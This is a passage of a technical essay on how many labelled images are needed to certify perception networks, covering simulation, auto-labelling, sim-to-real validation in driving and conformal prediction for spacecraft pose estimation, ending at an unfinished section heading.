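A monitor may stop a car in fog, but engineers who want to know how often its network is wrong in fog still need labelled images taken in fog. Suppose they want to show, with 95% confidence, that the error rate in one state is below 1%. If the true rate were 1%, $n$ independent images would contain no error with a probability of $0.99^n$, which drops just below 0.05 at $n = 299$. So 299 images without an error are enough. For an error limit $p$ and a permitted chance $\delta$ of being wrong, the rule is

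$$n \ge \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln(1-p)}$$

With $\delta = 0.05$ and a small $p$, this is close to $3/p$.

A limit of 1% per image looks lax next to aviation requirements. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) cites a limit of $10^{-9}$ failures per flight hour for a key aircraft component, and testing that directly would take about three billion hours without a failure. With an abstraction, the smaller test of the 1% limit is worthwhile because an accident usually takes several wrong estimates in a row. Errors with a common cause, such as low sun, reduce this advantage.

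### From one state to the whole domain

TaxiNet has fifteen states, which make 30 cells if each combination of a state and a light condition (bright or dark) counts as one cell. At 299 images per cell, that requires 8,970 images. But each of the 30 bounds has a 5% chance of being wrong. If the true error rate were 1% in every cell, at least one cell would pass by luck about 78% of the time. Engineers can divide the 5% by 30 so that all 30 bounds hold with 95% confidence, which raises the requirement to 637 images per cell, or 19,110 in total.

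The next table adds more conditions, always with 95% confidence in all the bounds together.

| Conditions | Cells | Images for a 1% limit | Images for a 0.1% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bright or dark light | 30 | 19,110 | 191,820 |
| Also dry, rain or snow | 90 | 67,140 | 674,280 |
| Also morning, noon or evening | 270 | 231,120 | 2,319,300 |
| Also a new or worn camera | 540 | 499,500 | 5,012,820 |

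Nearly all of the growth comes from the number of cells. Joint confidence adds much less, raising the images per cell for the 1% limit only from 637 in the first row to 925 in the last.

Real lists of conditions are longer. *Dataset Definition Standard (DDS)* (Cappi, Chapdelaine and colleagues, 2020), a guide by French rail, aerospace and automotive engineers, lists conditions that affect how signals appear on a train's camera. Fog, heat haze, rain, snow and cloud have three levels each, and four more variables describe the light, giving 13,122 combinations. With fifteen states, a 1% limit in every cell would take about 297 million images. Some combinations, such as heavy snow in strong heat haze, hardly occur, but removing half of all the combinations would still leave far too many. Engineers therefore have to merge conditions and hope that the network behaves the same way in all the conditions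 they merge, which TaxiNet did not do in bright and dark light.

### Errors and neighbouring frames

All of these figures are minimums, because they assume that the network makes no errors in the test. A single error raises the requirement for one cell from 299 images to 473. To have a 90% chance of getting through all 19,110 images without an error, a network would need a true error rate of about 1 in 180,000, although the engineers only want to show that it is below 1 in 100. A practical test has to allow some errors. Cappi and colleagues recommend a formula that does, where $\hat{p}$ is the error rate in the test and the bound holds with a probability of at least $1-\delta$:

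$$p \le \hat{p} + \sqrt{\frac{2\hat{p}}{n}\ln\frac{1}{\delta}} + \frac{2}{n}\ln\frac{1}{\delta}$$

A limit of 1% at 95% confidence requires 600 labelled images if none of the estimates is wrong, and about 3,100 if one in 200 is wrong.

TaxiNet's heading error rates, 8.75% in bright light and 46.13% in the dark, are far above 1%. An abstraction can still use such a network, but it needs a narrow range for each rate. Measuring the rate to within one percentage point at 95% confidence takes about 3,100 labelled images in bright light and 9,500 in the dark, so an unreliable network needs more labelled images than a good one for the same precision.

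These counts also assume independent images, but the 299 that a camera takes in ten seconds at 30 frames a second all show the same piece of taxiway. In *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, Patel and Jung (2026) measured how much this matters for networks that detect cars in laser scans. They tested whether a rule for rejecting uncertain detections keeps the share of wrong ones below a limit when conditions change, for example from clear weather to rain. They got a definite answer in 168 of 240 cases when they counted every frame as independent, but in only 5 when they counted each continuous recording as a single observation.

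At the confidence level Patel and Jung used, establishing a limit of 1% on the rate of wrong detections takes at least 368 separate recordings. The validation part of nuScenes, a driving dataset, has 24 daytime recordings in rain, and only 9 to 12 of them were available for each test. Twelve recordings with no wrong detections would show with 95% confidence only that the rate is below 22%.

Counting trips is therefore more useful than counting images. The 5% can be divided among the cells even if the images in different cells are related, so one trip can supply an image for every state it passes through. If each trip passed through all fifteen TaxiNet states, 637 trips in each lighting condition, or 1,274 in total, would be enough for the 1% limit. Ordinary trips don't pass through all fifteen, because pilots stay near the centreline.

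### Where real labels come from

Instruments can label images with the vehicle's own position. On a taxiway, engineers can use surveyed marks or a satellite receiver with correction signals, which is accurate to a few centimetres. In a laboratory, they can use motion-capture cameras. The instruments' clocks must also match the image timestamps, because an aircraft rolling at 10 m/s moves a metre in a tenth of a second. Once the equipment works, each extra label costs almost nothing, but the trips, the crew and the wait for the right weather are expensive. Someone also has to stage dangerous states hundreds of times, for example by steering an aircraft to the edge of a wet taxiway at night with its nose pointing outwards.

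People usually have to label other objects, such as cars and pedestrians. For the driving dataset *MUSES* (2024), annotators spent 11,827 hours labelling 2,500 images, or nearly five hours per image. The easiest images took three hours and the hardest took 8 hours 40 minutes. Annotators spent nearly half of the total time checking and correcting the initial labels.

Other driving datasets took much less time to label. For *KITTI-360* (2021), annotators marked objects in three dimensions and finished a batch of about 240 frames in three hours, or 45 seconds per frame. The paper compares this with 1.5 hours for a pixel-accurate label in an earlier dataset. The method saves time because neighbouring frames show the same objects, which also means that the frames are not independent. If only one frame from each batch counts as evidence, labelling takes three hours per image.

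Prices are harder to find because companies keep their costs confidential. *Reducing DNN Labelling Cost using Surprise Adequacy* (2020), a case study at Hyundai, instead cites a public rate of $0.87 for one worker to outline one object. If an image has five to ten objects and three workers outline each one for reliability, it costs $13 to $26. At that rate, 19,110 images would cost about $250,000 to $500,000.

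The first version of the aircraft landing dataset *LARD* (2023) included only 103 images from real landing footage, because labelling them by hand took so long. Those 103 images are about a third of what a single cell needs for the 1% limit.

Developers may also have to pay for labelled images more than once. Cappi and colleagues advise keeping the test images secret until engineers have fully validated the network, so engineers who use those images to improve a network that failed need new ones for the next test. Acuna, Philion and Fidler (2021) say in *Towards Optimal Strategies for Training Self-Driving Perception Models in Simulation* that new sensors can mean repeating much of the collection and labelling.

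### What simulation makes possible and what it costs

A simulator can label an object completely hidden behind a truck, which no human annotator could do. Labelled images of a rare event also cost no more than those of a common one.

Watson and colleagues used this freedom in the model racing car part of their scenario study. They simulated 1,000 laser scans for every state in each of three kinds of track segment. Their grid has up to 2,040 combinations of position and heading per segment, so the set may contain as many as six million scans. Collecting that many by placing a real model car by hand every ten seconds would take about 17,000 hours. However, they drew the scans from a small area around the centre of each state, so even six million may leave gaps between these areas. They built a second set in the same way to measure the network's errors, but it came from the same simulator and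 so can't reveal the simulator's flaws.

Simulated labels are not free either. *LARD 2.0* contains about 110,000 landing images from five sources, among them satellite maps and flight simulators. Each source took 15 to 40 hours to render, after which software labelled all its images in a few minutes. But the labels depend on the positions of the runway corners, and the public database of these positions is typically off by a few metres, enough to make a label useless. The same coordinates can also appear in slightly different places in each source. The team therefore had to calibrate every source separately:

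1. Place a virtual camera above the end of each runway, looking straight down.
2. Inspect the pictures and discard runways with missing or unreadable markings.
3. Label the markings in 500 pictures by hand and train a detector to find them in the rest.
4. Calculate the true coordinates of the corners from the detector's output and the camera's position.

Even so, about a quarter of the planned images were unusable, some because the camera ended up inside a hill or below the ground. The dataset is also limited to good weather because the satellite maps cannot show clouds or rain, and the maps have little support for night scenes. The flight simulators can show all of these, but someone still has to build and check the scenes.

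Finding out whether the images are realistic enough takes more work. Acuna and colleagues point out that it is extremely hard to specify every material in a scene and how a sensor responds to it, and that neural networks are very sensitive to the resulting differences. *LARD 2.0* includes a runway detector trained only on images from X-Plane, the flight simulator used in much of the TaxiNet work. The detector did well on other X-Plane images but poorly on images from the other four sources, so a confusion matrix built in X-Plane would have made it look reliable.

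Comparing simulated images with each other cannot show which source is closest to reality. If the simulated error rate in a cell is 8.75% and engineers want to confirm it to within one percentage point on a real taxiway, they need about 3,100 independent real images, the same number as without a simulator. Pairing each real trial with a simulated copy can reduce this number if the two tend to succeed and fail together.

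### Labels made by other models

Large models can now produce many of the labels that people used to draw. *Auto-Labeling Data for Object Detection* (2025) used them to label training images and achieved about 90,000 times as much detection performance per dollar as with human labels. The resulting detectors were competitive on two collections of everyday photographs. For harder collections, including one of driving scenes, the paper recommends weighing the savings against the loss in performance.

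The savings are much smaller when people stay involved. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that SAM 2, a model that outlines objects, cuts manual work by up to 33–36% with nearly the same accuracy as human labels. In *A scalable framework for annotating photovoltaic cell defects in electroluminescence images* (2022), a study of solar-cell inspection, an expert needed 19.9 seconds per image, while automatic labelling followed by human review took 11.7 seconds in total.

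Training can tolerate some wrong labels. In the 2025 auto-labelling experiments, the best detectors did not always come from the labels most similar to human ones. A safety test, however, uses the labels to determine what counts as an error. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases* (2022) gives the example of a stop-sign detector that must miss fewer than 149 signs in 100,000 images, and assumes a test set of perfect quality. If 150 of those images had no stop sign but were wrongly labelled as having one, a perfect detector would fail.

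Mistakes in the other direction are more dangerous. Suppose the detector misses 300 signs, most of them in glare, and the labelling model misses 200 of the same signs. Those 200 images never enter the test set, so the detector appears to have missed only 100 signs and passes. This could realistically happen because both models work from the same pixels. Cappi and colleagues describe a common shortcut in which engineers recheck labels only for the images on which the network did worst. This would clear the perfect detector but would never find the 200 missing signs, because their labels match the network's output.

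Models can check labels as well as make them. *AutoVDC* (Vasa, Ramadwar and colleagues, 2025) uses one network to pick out suspicious labels and a vision-language model, which takes both images and text, to check them. It found 39 previously unknown errors in KITTI, a driving dataset whose labels researchers have used as ground truth for years. Without extra training, though, the vision-language models were good at recognising when a label had the wrong kind of object but weak at recognising when it had the wrong position, and an abstraction for taxiing or lane keeping depends on positions.

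Cappi and colleagues recommend that experts check a representative sample of the labels. The size of that sample follows from a simple inequality:

$$\Pr(\text{network wrong}) \le \Pr(\text{network and label disagree}) + \Pr(\text{label wrong})$$

The labels can show that the network's error rate is below 1% only if far fewer than 1% of them are wrong, say 0.1%. Confirming that with 95% confidence takes 2,995 hand-checked labels without a mistake. If wrong labels are equally likely in all 30 cells, one check covers the whole dataset, and people check 2,995 labels instead of making 19,110. But if wrong labels are concentrated in glare or rain, each cell needs its own check of 2,995 labels, which is more work than labelling the cell's 637 images by hand.

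## Driving: whether failures in simulation predict failures on the road

Simulated labels help engineers measure a network's errors on the road only if the network makes similar errors on simulated and real images. Visual similarity isn't enough, because the network can miss a pedestrian in a realistic rendering but detect the same pedestrian in a photograph of the scene.

"Similar errors" can also mean two different things. The network may be wrong equally often in simulation and in reality, or it may be wrong in the same scenes. Suppose engineers recreate 1,000 real scenes in a simulator and run one network on both versions, with this invented result:

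| | Wrong on the real image | Right on the real image |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong on the simulated image | 20 | 80 |
| Right on the simulated image | 80 | 820 |

The error rate is exactly 10% in both, yet only 20 scenes cause an error in both. The two versions agree in 840 scenes, which sounds good until one works out that completely unrelated errors would give agreement in 820. The correlation corrects for this. With $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ for the four counts, read row by row, it is

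$$\phi = \frac{ad-bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}} = \frac{20\cdot 820-80\cdot 80}{100\cdot 900} \approx 0.11$$

If the two versions shared 80 of their 100 errors, the error rates would still be 10% but the correlation would be 0.78.

A probabilistic abstraction can tolerate a low correlation as long as the error rate is right in each state and condition. But the table could also come from 900 scenes near the lane centre and 100 at its edge, with all 80 errors that occur only in reality at the edge and all the simulated errors near the centre. The error rate at the edge would then be zero in simulation and 80% in reality. Methods developed for robot manipulation that use simulated trials to reduce the number of real ones depend on the correlation itself.

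### Repeating simulated failures on a track

The most direct test is to find failures in a simulator and stage them with a real car. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, did this at a test site in California with a car running Apollo, an open-source self-driving system that detects obstacles with a laser scanner. They built a digital copy of the site and simulated one scenario 1,294 times, in which the car turns right at an intersection while a pedestrian starts to cross, hesitates and walks on. The start time, the distance walked before hesitating and the length of the hesitation varied at random. In 2% of the simulations, the centres of the car and the pedestrian came within 2.5 m of each other, which counted as unsafe.

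The team picked two unsafe cases, three that were safe by a smaller margin and two that were clearly safe. They repeated each several times on the track, with a dummy on a motor-driven platform as the pedestrian:

| | Unsafe on the track | Safe on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe in simulation | 5 | 3 |
| Safe in simulation | 1 | 14 |

The correlation is 0.61. The four mismatches may not be simulator errors, because track runs of the same case also had different outcomes. One of the unsafe cases was unsafe in two of four track runs, the other in three of four, and one of the marginal cases in one of three. With one verdict for each of the seven cases, the simulator matched 19 of the 23 runs, the most that any set of seven verdicts could have matched. Some of the variation came from the equipment, because a person had to start the dummy by hand when a countdown ended. In one case, the smallest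 distance between car and dummy ranged from 3.4 m to 14.4 m across runs.

This is a better result than 0.61 suggests, but the correlation depends on how the researchers chose the cases and means little without that information. Cases that failed in simulation made up 8 of the 23 track runs but only 2% of the original simulations. If the rates in the table held for that original mix, the correlation would fall to about 0.29, and roughly five in six unsafe runs on the track would come from cases that were safe in simulation. That estimate is very rough because it rests on a single unsafe run out of 15 (95% interval 0.2% to 32%), and ten of those 15 runs were marginal cases.

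The study contains even less evidence about perception. Fremont and colleagues attributed only one of the six unsafe runs to a perception failure, in which Apollo didn't detect the pedestrian dummy for at least a second and the car hit it. In another run, Apollo wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. In the other four, it kept switching between yielding and going first. Indecisive planning can occur both in simulation and on the track even if the simulated sensor data are poor, so a high correlation between safety verdicts doesn't show that perception errors in simulation match those on the track.

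The team also fed the conditions measured on the track back into the simulator. The real and simulated paths differed by 5 to 11, measured as the worst deviation in metres or seconds, while repeated simulations differed from each other by 1 to 4. The team concluded that the simulator was not accurate enough to give guarantees about the real car. Getting such guarantees from track tests would also take a lot of work. About eight people spent half a day setting up and another half day on some 25 runs. At that pace, the 299 runs needed for a single 1% limit would take them 12 days.

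### Searching road recordings for the same scene

Car companies and universities have recorded and labelled many real scenes, so a simulated failure may have a counterpart in their data. Kim, Shenoy and colleagues (2021), in *Querying Labelled Data with Scenario Programs for Sim-to-Real Validation*, wrote a program that searches for such counterparts. Engineers describe the simulated scene in Scenic, the language that Torfah and colleagues used for their TaxiNet monitor. The program then checks whether that description could have generated the arrangement of cars and pedestrians in each labelled image. Engineers can run their network on the matching images to see whether it fails there too.

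The team searched 700 images from the driving dataset nuScenes for five kinds of scene. They tested the search but didn't run a perception network on the matches. The last column of the table is therefore a calculation of what engineers could conclude, at 95% confidence, if a network made no errors on the matches and the images were independent.

| Scene | Correct matches | Upper limit on the error rate |
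|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian in an intersection | 50 | 5.8% |
| Two vehicles crossing ahead | 7 | 35% |
| Own car driving against traffic, another vehicle within 10 m | 2 | 78% |
| Two vehicles in each direction on a two-lane road | 2 | 78% |
| Car cutting in from the right | 0 | none |

The dangerous scenes, for which simulation is most useful, mostly have few matches or none. A larger dataset would help, and engineers can at least use an empty result to decide what to record next. For the pedestrian scene, the program returned 58 images, but eight were wrong because a pedestrian labelled as being in the intersection was on a nearby pavement. Three people who searched the same images by hand agreed on only 42, so the program also found matches that they had missed.

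The nuScenes labels used in the search give only the position, heading and type of each object. If a simulated failure depends on low sun, the search will return scenes with matching cars but different lighting, and the network may do well on all of them. Engineers would then mistake a real weakness in the network for a flaw in the simulator.

A match also covered only a single moment. Kim, Shanker and colleagues (2025), in *Querying Labeled Time Series Data with Scenario Programs*, extended the search to recordings, so engineers can search for a car that follows its lane and then swerves around a stopped vehicle. They report that the new program is more accurate than commercial vision-language models and orders of magnitude faster. Engineers can also check whether a network's errors persist across consecutive frames, which single images can't show. But the recorded car still follows the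 path its driver took, so engineers need a model or a simulator to estimate how those errors would affect steering.

### One network on matched images

Researchers can also start with real images and recreate each one in simulation, instead of searching for real counterparts to simulated images. In *A performance contextualization approach to validating camera models for robot simulation*, Elmquist, Serban and Negrut (2022) drove a one-sixth-scale car between small red and green cones in a laboratory. Motion-capture cameras recorded the positions of the car and cones, and the team rendered the same drive in a hand-built virtual copy of the room. They trained one cone detector on real images and another on simulated ones, then ran each detector on both sets of images.

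The detector trained on real images did almost equally well on real and simulated images, while the one trained in simulation did much worse on real images than on simulated ones. A simulator can thus be a good test for one network and a bad test for another that does the same job. This is encouraging for perception abstractions, because engineers usually want to test a network already trained on real data.

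Elmquist and colleagues also measured how much of a mismatch is noise. They rendered the drive again, changing only the camera's position by about a centimetre and its angle by about a degree, and the results for individual cones differed noticeably. Results from real and simulated images will therefore differ for some cones even with a perfect camera model, because nobody can measure a real camera's position exactly.

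To reduce this noise, they compared groups of cones instead of individual ones. For each cone, they collected all real and simulated cones whose immediate surroundings had a similar layout. They measured the accuracy of a detection as the overlap between the detected and true outlines, from 0 to 1. They then calculated how far the accuracies in one group would have to shift, on average, to match those in the other. These groups serve much the same purpose as the states in a perception abstraction. In the laboratory comparison, however, only about half of the cones had a similar counterpart in the other set, and the rest were left out. In a second test, in a hallway, cluttered views were left out most often.

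### Streets rebuilt from recordings

Elmquist and colleagues modelled a room by hand, but a whole city would take too much work to model that way. *Neural scene reconstruction* avoids this work by fitting a three-dimensional model to recordings from a real drive. Software can then render the street from positions where the car never was, or with other vehicles moved. *UniSim* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) is such a simulator, built from eight-second recordings of San Francisco.

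They tested it with a vehicle detector trained only on real images. The detector's score combines how many vehicles it finds with how many of its detections are correct, on a scale of 0 to 100. It scored 40.9 on real images from 24 recordings not used in its training. The next table gives its scores on images of the same drives simulated by UniSim and two older rendering methods. The last two columns come from nine of the recordings.

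| Simulator | Score on the original path | Score 2 m to the side | Agreement with real detections | Difference between plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniSim | 40.2 | 37.0 | 0.82 | 6.1 m |
| Free View Synthesis | 36.9 | 30.3 | 0.80 | 6.2 m |
| Instant-NGP | 22.6 | 18.1 | 0.42 | 13.4 m |

On the original path, UniSim almost closes the gap between the average detection scores on real and simulated images, from 4.0 points with Free View Synthesis to 0.7. But the agreement figure, which scores the simulated detections as if the real ones were the truth, barely improves. A perfect match would be 1. The last column shows the distance between the car's planned positions five seconds ahead when the same software plans from real and from simulated images. UniSim does hardly better on this measure than Free View Synthesis.

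Part of the 6 m may come from the planner's own sensitivity, since a tiny change in a detection can switch it from braking to driving on. Elmquist and colleagues' test with a slightly moved camera would help here, because it measures how much results differ when nothing important has changed. The comparison on the original path was also easy for UniSim, which had used all of those images to build its model.

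The images rendered from 2 m to the side are more valuable because a drive along the lane centre could supply labelled images from the lane's edge, where ordinary trips record almost no data. They are also harder to check. No real camera was 2 m to the side during the drive, so nobody knows what the detector would have scored on real images from there. The drop from 40.9 to 37.0 may come from rendering flaws, a harder view or both.

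UniSim also cannot change the lighting, because its model stores the brightness of each surface as the camera recorded it. A simulation built from a noon recording therefore cannot show the network's errors in low sun. Reconstruction can fill in missing states only under conditions that someone has already recorded.

### Newer reconstructions

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 use *Gaussian splatting*, which represents a scene as a large number of soft, coloured blobs and can render it in real time. Some of these studies address weaknesses in the UniSim test.

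*Diffusion-guided Generalizable Enhancer for Urban Scene Reconstruction* (2026) checks renderings from a new viewpoint against real images. It reconstructs each scene from the front camera alone, then renders the view from the front-left camera, for which real images exist. Detections on the rendered and real images agree closely, and the paper calls the remaining gap minimal. However, switching to another camera on the same car mostly turns the view, while a car that drifts across its lane also moves sideways, which reveals previously hidden surfaces.

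*Industrial-Grade Sensor Simulation via Gaussian Splatting* (2025) tests the whole driving system. It replays 50 recorded clips in which the car follows another vehicle or another vehicle cuts in, and measures how far the simulated car drifts from its real path. Some drift comes from the models of traffic and vehicle movement, so a second replay skips the camera and uses the detections from the real drive. Any extra drift in the full replay comes from the rendered images and the perception software. The paper concludes that developers no longer need to skip perception in such replays.

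*Cam2Sim* (2026) reconstructs a real street in the CARLA simulator to test an end-to-end driving model, a single network that turns camera images into driving commands. It compares CARLA's standard images with images rendered by Gaussian splatting. The simulated drives were closer to the real ones with Gaussian splatting. This shows that better images can make a model's behaviour in simulation more realistic, but the evidence comes from one urban scenario.

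Rendered images can also affect perception and planning differently. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) tested a driving network trained on real data on two sets of rendered views. The accuracy of the network's map of its surroundings changed little between the two, while its driving score fell more. The paper infers that the planner handles unfamiliar situations badly and that rendering flaws play a smaller part. That may be right, but map accuracy is averaged over the whole scene, so a few errors directly in front of the car could spoil the plan while hardly changing the average.

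Engineers can also include more of the real system in the test. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) compares pure simulation with set-ups that use a real vehicle. Using a real vehicle nearly eliminates differences in movement, and mixed reality, which combines real and virtual surroundings, also reduces perception errors. These set-ups cost more than simulation but less than a full road test. The paper recommends simulation for early and broad testing, then mixed reality where accurate perception matters. It warns that generative methods for making simulated images look real can add objects or details that were not in the original images.

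The newer work makes it much more plausible that a network trained on real data will do about as well on reconstructed streets as on real ones. However, its results are mostly averages over many objects or clips, or come from very few scenarios. Researchers would need to count, scene by scene, the errors that occur in both simulation and reality and those that occur in only one to produce a table like the one for the track test.

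### World models that generate the street

A *world model* is a neural network that has learned from recordings to predict what happens next. Given a few images of a street and a command such as "turn left", it generates a video of the drive. It doesn't need a recording of that drive, so it can produce scenes that no reconstruction covers, but there is often no real video to compare them with.

Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues (2026), in *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict*, propose conditions that a world model should meet before engineers use its results as safety evidence. They arrange them in five levels, each of which requires the ones below it:

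| Level | What developers have to show |
|---|---|
| L0 | The videos look realistic and stay coherent over time. |
| L1 | Different commands lead to correspondingly different videos. |
| L2 | The model's reactions match reality within declared conditions and for a declared length of time, and it rejects inputs outside them. |
| L3 | Engineers can tell whether a failure comes from the world model or from the driving system under test. |
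| L4 | Within the declared conditions, results in the world model correlate with real results. |

A verdict of "safe" would count as evidence about a real car only at L4. The team tested the lower levels on two public world models, Vista from 2024 and Epona from 2025. Each model generated videos for 400 nuScenes clips with a commanded manoeuvre. Vista's videos were closer to real ones on the standard measure of visual quality (a distance of 151, against 159 for Epona). But Epona carried out the commanded manoeuvre in 54% of clips and Vista in 33%, compared with 12.5% by chance. The average distance from the commanded path stayed within 1.8 m, half the width of a lane, for 3.2 seconds with Epona and 1.6 seconds with Vista.

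Two models are too few to show that visual quality is unrelated in general to how well a model follows commands. Epona's videos were also more realistic on one of the three L0 measures, the one based on the car's path instead of its surroundings. Still, the result shows that the simulator with the best-looking video can be the one that responds worse to steering. A duration of 3.2 seconds is also very short for a closed-loop test, since a perception error may take several seconds to push a car out of its lane.

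Oefinger and colleagues explain why world models have particular difficulty predicting the effects of perception errors. A world model learns from recordings of competent driving, and its predictions are reliable only for actions that are common in those recordings. Faulty perception may cause a car to steer towards a kerb or an oncoming truck, which human drivers rarely do, so the predictions are least reliable in the situations that matter most for safety.

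Perception abstractions face a further problem that the five levels don't address. An ordinary simulator can label each image with the car's position because the software placed the car. A world model's video may not match the command it was given, so the car's position in the video is unknown. Oefinger and colleagues had to estimate it with another network, which was off by 0.77 m on average even on real videos. That is accurate enough to recognise a left turn, but much too coarse to measure whether a lane-keeping network errs by 30 cm.

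L4 could also be met for the wrong reason, since it compares final verdicts and the track test shows that these can agree because of a flaw in planning. The proposal also sets no minimum correlation. Any minimum would require a fixed mix of scenes, because the same rates of agreement gave a correlation of 0.61 for one mix and 0.29 for another.

### What regulators ask of simulation evidence

European law lets manufacturers use simulation to support the approval of fully automated vehicles. Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426 requires them to show that their simulation tools are credible, and it names five properties to assess: what the tools can do, how accurately they reproduce real data, whether their data and algorithms are sound, what training their users need, and whether they suit the vehicle and its ODD. The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe, which develops vehicle rules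 for many countries, listed the same five in its guidelines on validating automated driving.

This approach judges a simulator by its intended use, which fits the evidence from driving. In the cone experiment, the same rendered room was a good test for one detector and a poor one for another, so a general certificate of realism would have been of little use. The EU regulation requires manufacturers to justify their own measures and thresholds, and doesn't prescribe one level of agreement for all simulators. The choice of measure matters because a manufacturer that compared only average error rates could overlook a network that fails at the edge of the lane on real roads but not in simulation.

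World models are harder to assess with these procedures. According to Oefinger and colleagues, the established methods for assessing simulators assume that engineers built the simulator from known physics and can check it against independent data. They note that a 2024 IEEE white paper mentions world models as an emerging technology for testing automated driving but gives no criteria for accepting their results.

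## Spacecraft pose estimation calibrated on rendered images

The European Space Agency (ESA) points out that spacecraft have no equivalent of a car's road test, where engineers can stage simulated failures on a track. Nobody can debug a spacecraft on site either, so its perception system has to work the first time it encounters its target, on images that engineers could not label beforehand.

### Why orbit supplies almost no labels

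A servicer is a spacecraft that approaches a satellite to repair it or remove it from orbit. To plan a path that avoids a collision, it needs the target satellite's *pose*, meaning its position and orientation relative to the servicer. Many targets are broken satellites that send no signals and carry no navigation markers, so the servicer has to work out the pose with its own sensors. Single cameras are popular for this because they are small, light and use little power, according to *A Survey on Deep Learning-Based Monocular Spacecraft Pose Estimation* (Pauly, Rharbaoui and colleagues, 2023).

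Close encounters between two satellites are rare and expensive, so labelled images from orbit are scarce. Park and D'Amico (2024), in *Bridging the Domain Gap for Flight-Ready Spaceborne Vision*, tested their networks on just 25, which show Tango, a satellite that another spacecraft approached during the Swedish PRISMA mission. Engineers usually train on rendered images instead and test on photographs of a mock-up in a laboratory, where a robotic testbed supplies the labels.

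The SPEED+ dataset has 59,960 rendered images of Tango and 9,531 photographs of a half-scale model. The 6,740 Lightbox photographs show the model in diffuse light, like sunlight reflected from the Earth. The other 2,791, called Sunlamp, show it lit directly by a lamp, which causes strong reflections and lens flare.

### Conformal prediction

Even a network with a small average error can be badly wrong on a particular image, and the servicer has to know when to trust it. Chenni, Rathinam and Aouada (2026), in *Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift*, approach this problem with *conformal prediction*, which replaces a single estimate with a set that contains the truth with a chosen probability. It works with any trained network:

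1. Take a calibration set of $n$ labelled images that played no part in training.
2. Give each image a score that grows with the network's error.
3. Choose a permitted miss rate $\alpha$, such as 10%. The threshold $\tau$ is the $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$-th smallest score.
4. For a new image, the set contains every possible answer whose score would be at most $\tau$.

With 19 calibration images and a permitted miss rate of 10%, the threshold is the 18th smallest score. If nothing distinguishes a new image from the calibration images, its score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it is one of the two largest, so the set contains the truth with probability 18/20, or 90%.

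This argument needs the 20 images to be *exchangeable*, which means that shuffling them would not change their joint distribution. It makes no assumption about how good the network is, since a poor network simply gets a higher threshold and larger sets. In general, and if no two scores are equal,

$$1-\alpha \;\le\; \Pr(\text{truth in set}) \;\le\; 1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1}$$

The probability is an average over calibration sets as well as new images. With only 19 calibration images, an unlucky draw can bring the coverage of a 90% set down to about 74%. With 200, the coverage will usually lie between 86% and 94%.

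The guarantee is also an average over all views of the target. Coverage of 90% could mean 100% in four-fifths of the views and 50% in the rest. A single conformal threshold depends on how often each view occurs, unlike a confusion matrix. SPEED+ shows Tango in random poses, whereas a real approach passes through a particular sequence of them.

Consecutive video frames usually break exchangeability too. *Object Pose Estimation with Statistical Guarantees* (Yang and Pavone, 2023) develops the method that Chenni and colleagues use and, to avoid this problem, tests it on a dataset of eight small objects with well-separated camera positions. The dataset's makers divided the hemisphere above the objects into equal pieces and took at most one picture from each. With 200 calibration images, coverage generally stayed within five percentage points of the 90% target.

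### Eleven disks and a set of poses

The network of Chenni and colleagues looks for 11 fixed points on Tango. For each point $k$ it produces a heatmap, which assigns every pixel a probability of being the right one. Let $q_k$ be the most likely pixel, $p_k$ its probability and $y_k$ the true position. The score of an image is

$$s = \max_{k}\; p_k\,\lVert y_k-q_k\rVert$$

An error of 4 pixels with $p_k = 0.1$ contributes 0.4, while an error of 20 pixels with $p_k = 0.01$ contributes 0.2. The score is the largest contribution among the 11 points, so it is highest when the network assigns high confidence to a point with a large error.

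In a new image, the score stays within the threshold if each true point lies in a disk of radius $\tau/p_k$ pixels around the estimated point $q_k$. With $\tau = 0.5$, the radius is 5 pixels where $p_k$ is 0.1 and 50 pixels where it is 0.01.

The *pose set* contains every pose in which the spacecraft would show all 11 points inside their disks. Given an accurate model of the satellite and the camera, the true pose is in the set exactly when all the true points are in their disks, so the pose set has the same coverage as the disks. If no pose fits all 11 disks, the set is empty and the servicer can detect that something is wrong. A *silent failure* occurs when the set contains some poses but not the true one, because the servicer then gets no warning.

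### Rendered calibration images, real test images

Chenni and colleagues trained the network on rendered images and calibrated it on other rendered images. They then applied it to all the laboratory photographs:

| Photographs | Permitted misses | Set contains the truth | Set is empty | Silent failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightbox | 10% | 80.4% | 11.6% | 8.0% |
| Lightbox | 20% | 31.2% | 27.5% | 41.3% |
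| Lightbox | 30% | 10.4% | 46.1% | 43.5% |
| Sunlamp | 10% | 66.0% | 15.9% | 18.1% |
| Sunlamp | 20% | 10.6% | 48.5% | 40.9% |
| Sunlamp | 30% | 1.5% | 72.4% | 26.0% |

Coverage is below the target in every row. The network makes larger errors on photographs, and its confidence apparently doesn't drop enough to compensate, so the scores of real images tend to rank near the top. Allowing a higher miss rate makes the shortfall much worse because it lowers the threshold. In two example photographs, the median disk radius at a 30% miss rate was below 4 pixels, and several true points lay outside their disks.

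In the last row, silent failures fall from 40.9% to 26.0%, but the share of non-empty Sunlamp sets that exclude the truth rises from 79% to about 94%. The second change matters more because the servicer can only detect whether a set is empty.

At a permitted miss rate of 5%, by contrast, coverage is 96.6% on Lightbox and 96.8% on Sunlamp, above the required 95%. A team that tested only this level would have concluded that rendered images are good enough for calibration. Coverage is probably high because the network is confidently wrong on a small share of the rendered images too, and at 5% these few images push the threshold above the scores of nearly all the photographs. The result is therefore weak evidence that rendered and real errors are alike, and a slightly different set of renderings could bring coverage below 95%.

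### Translating the calibration images

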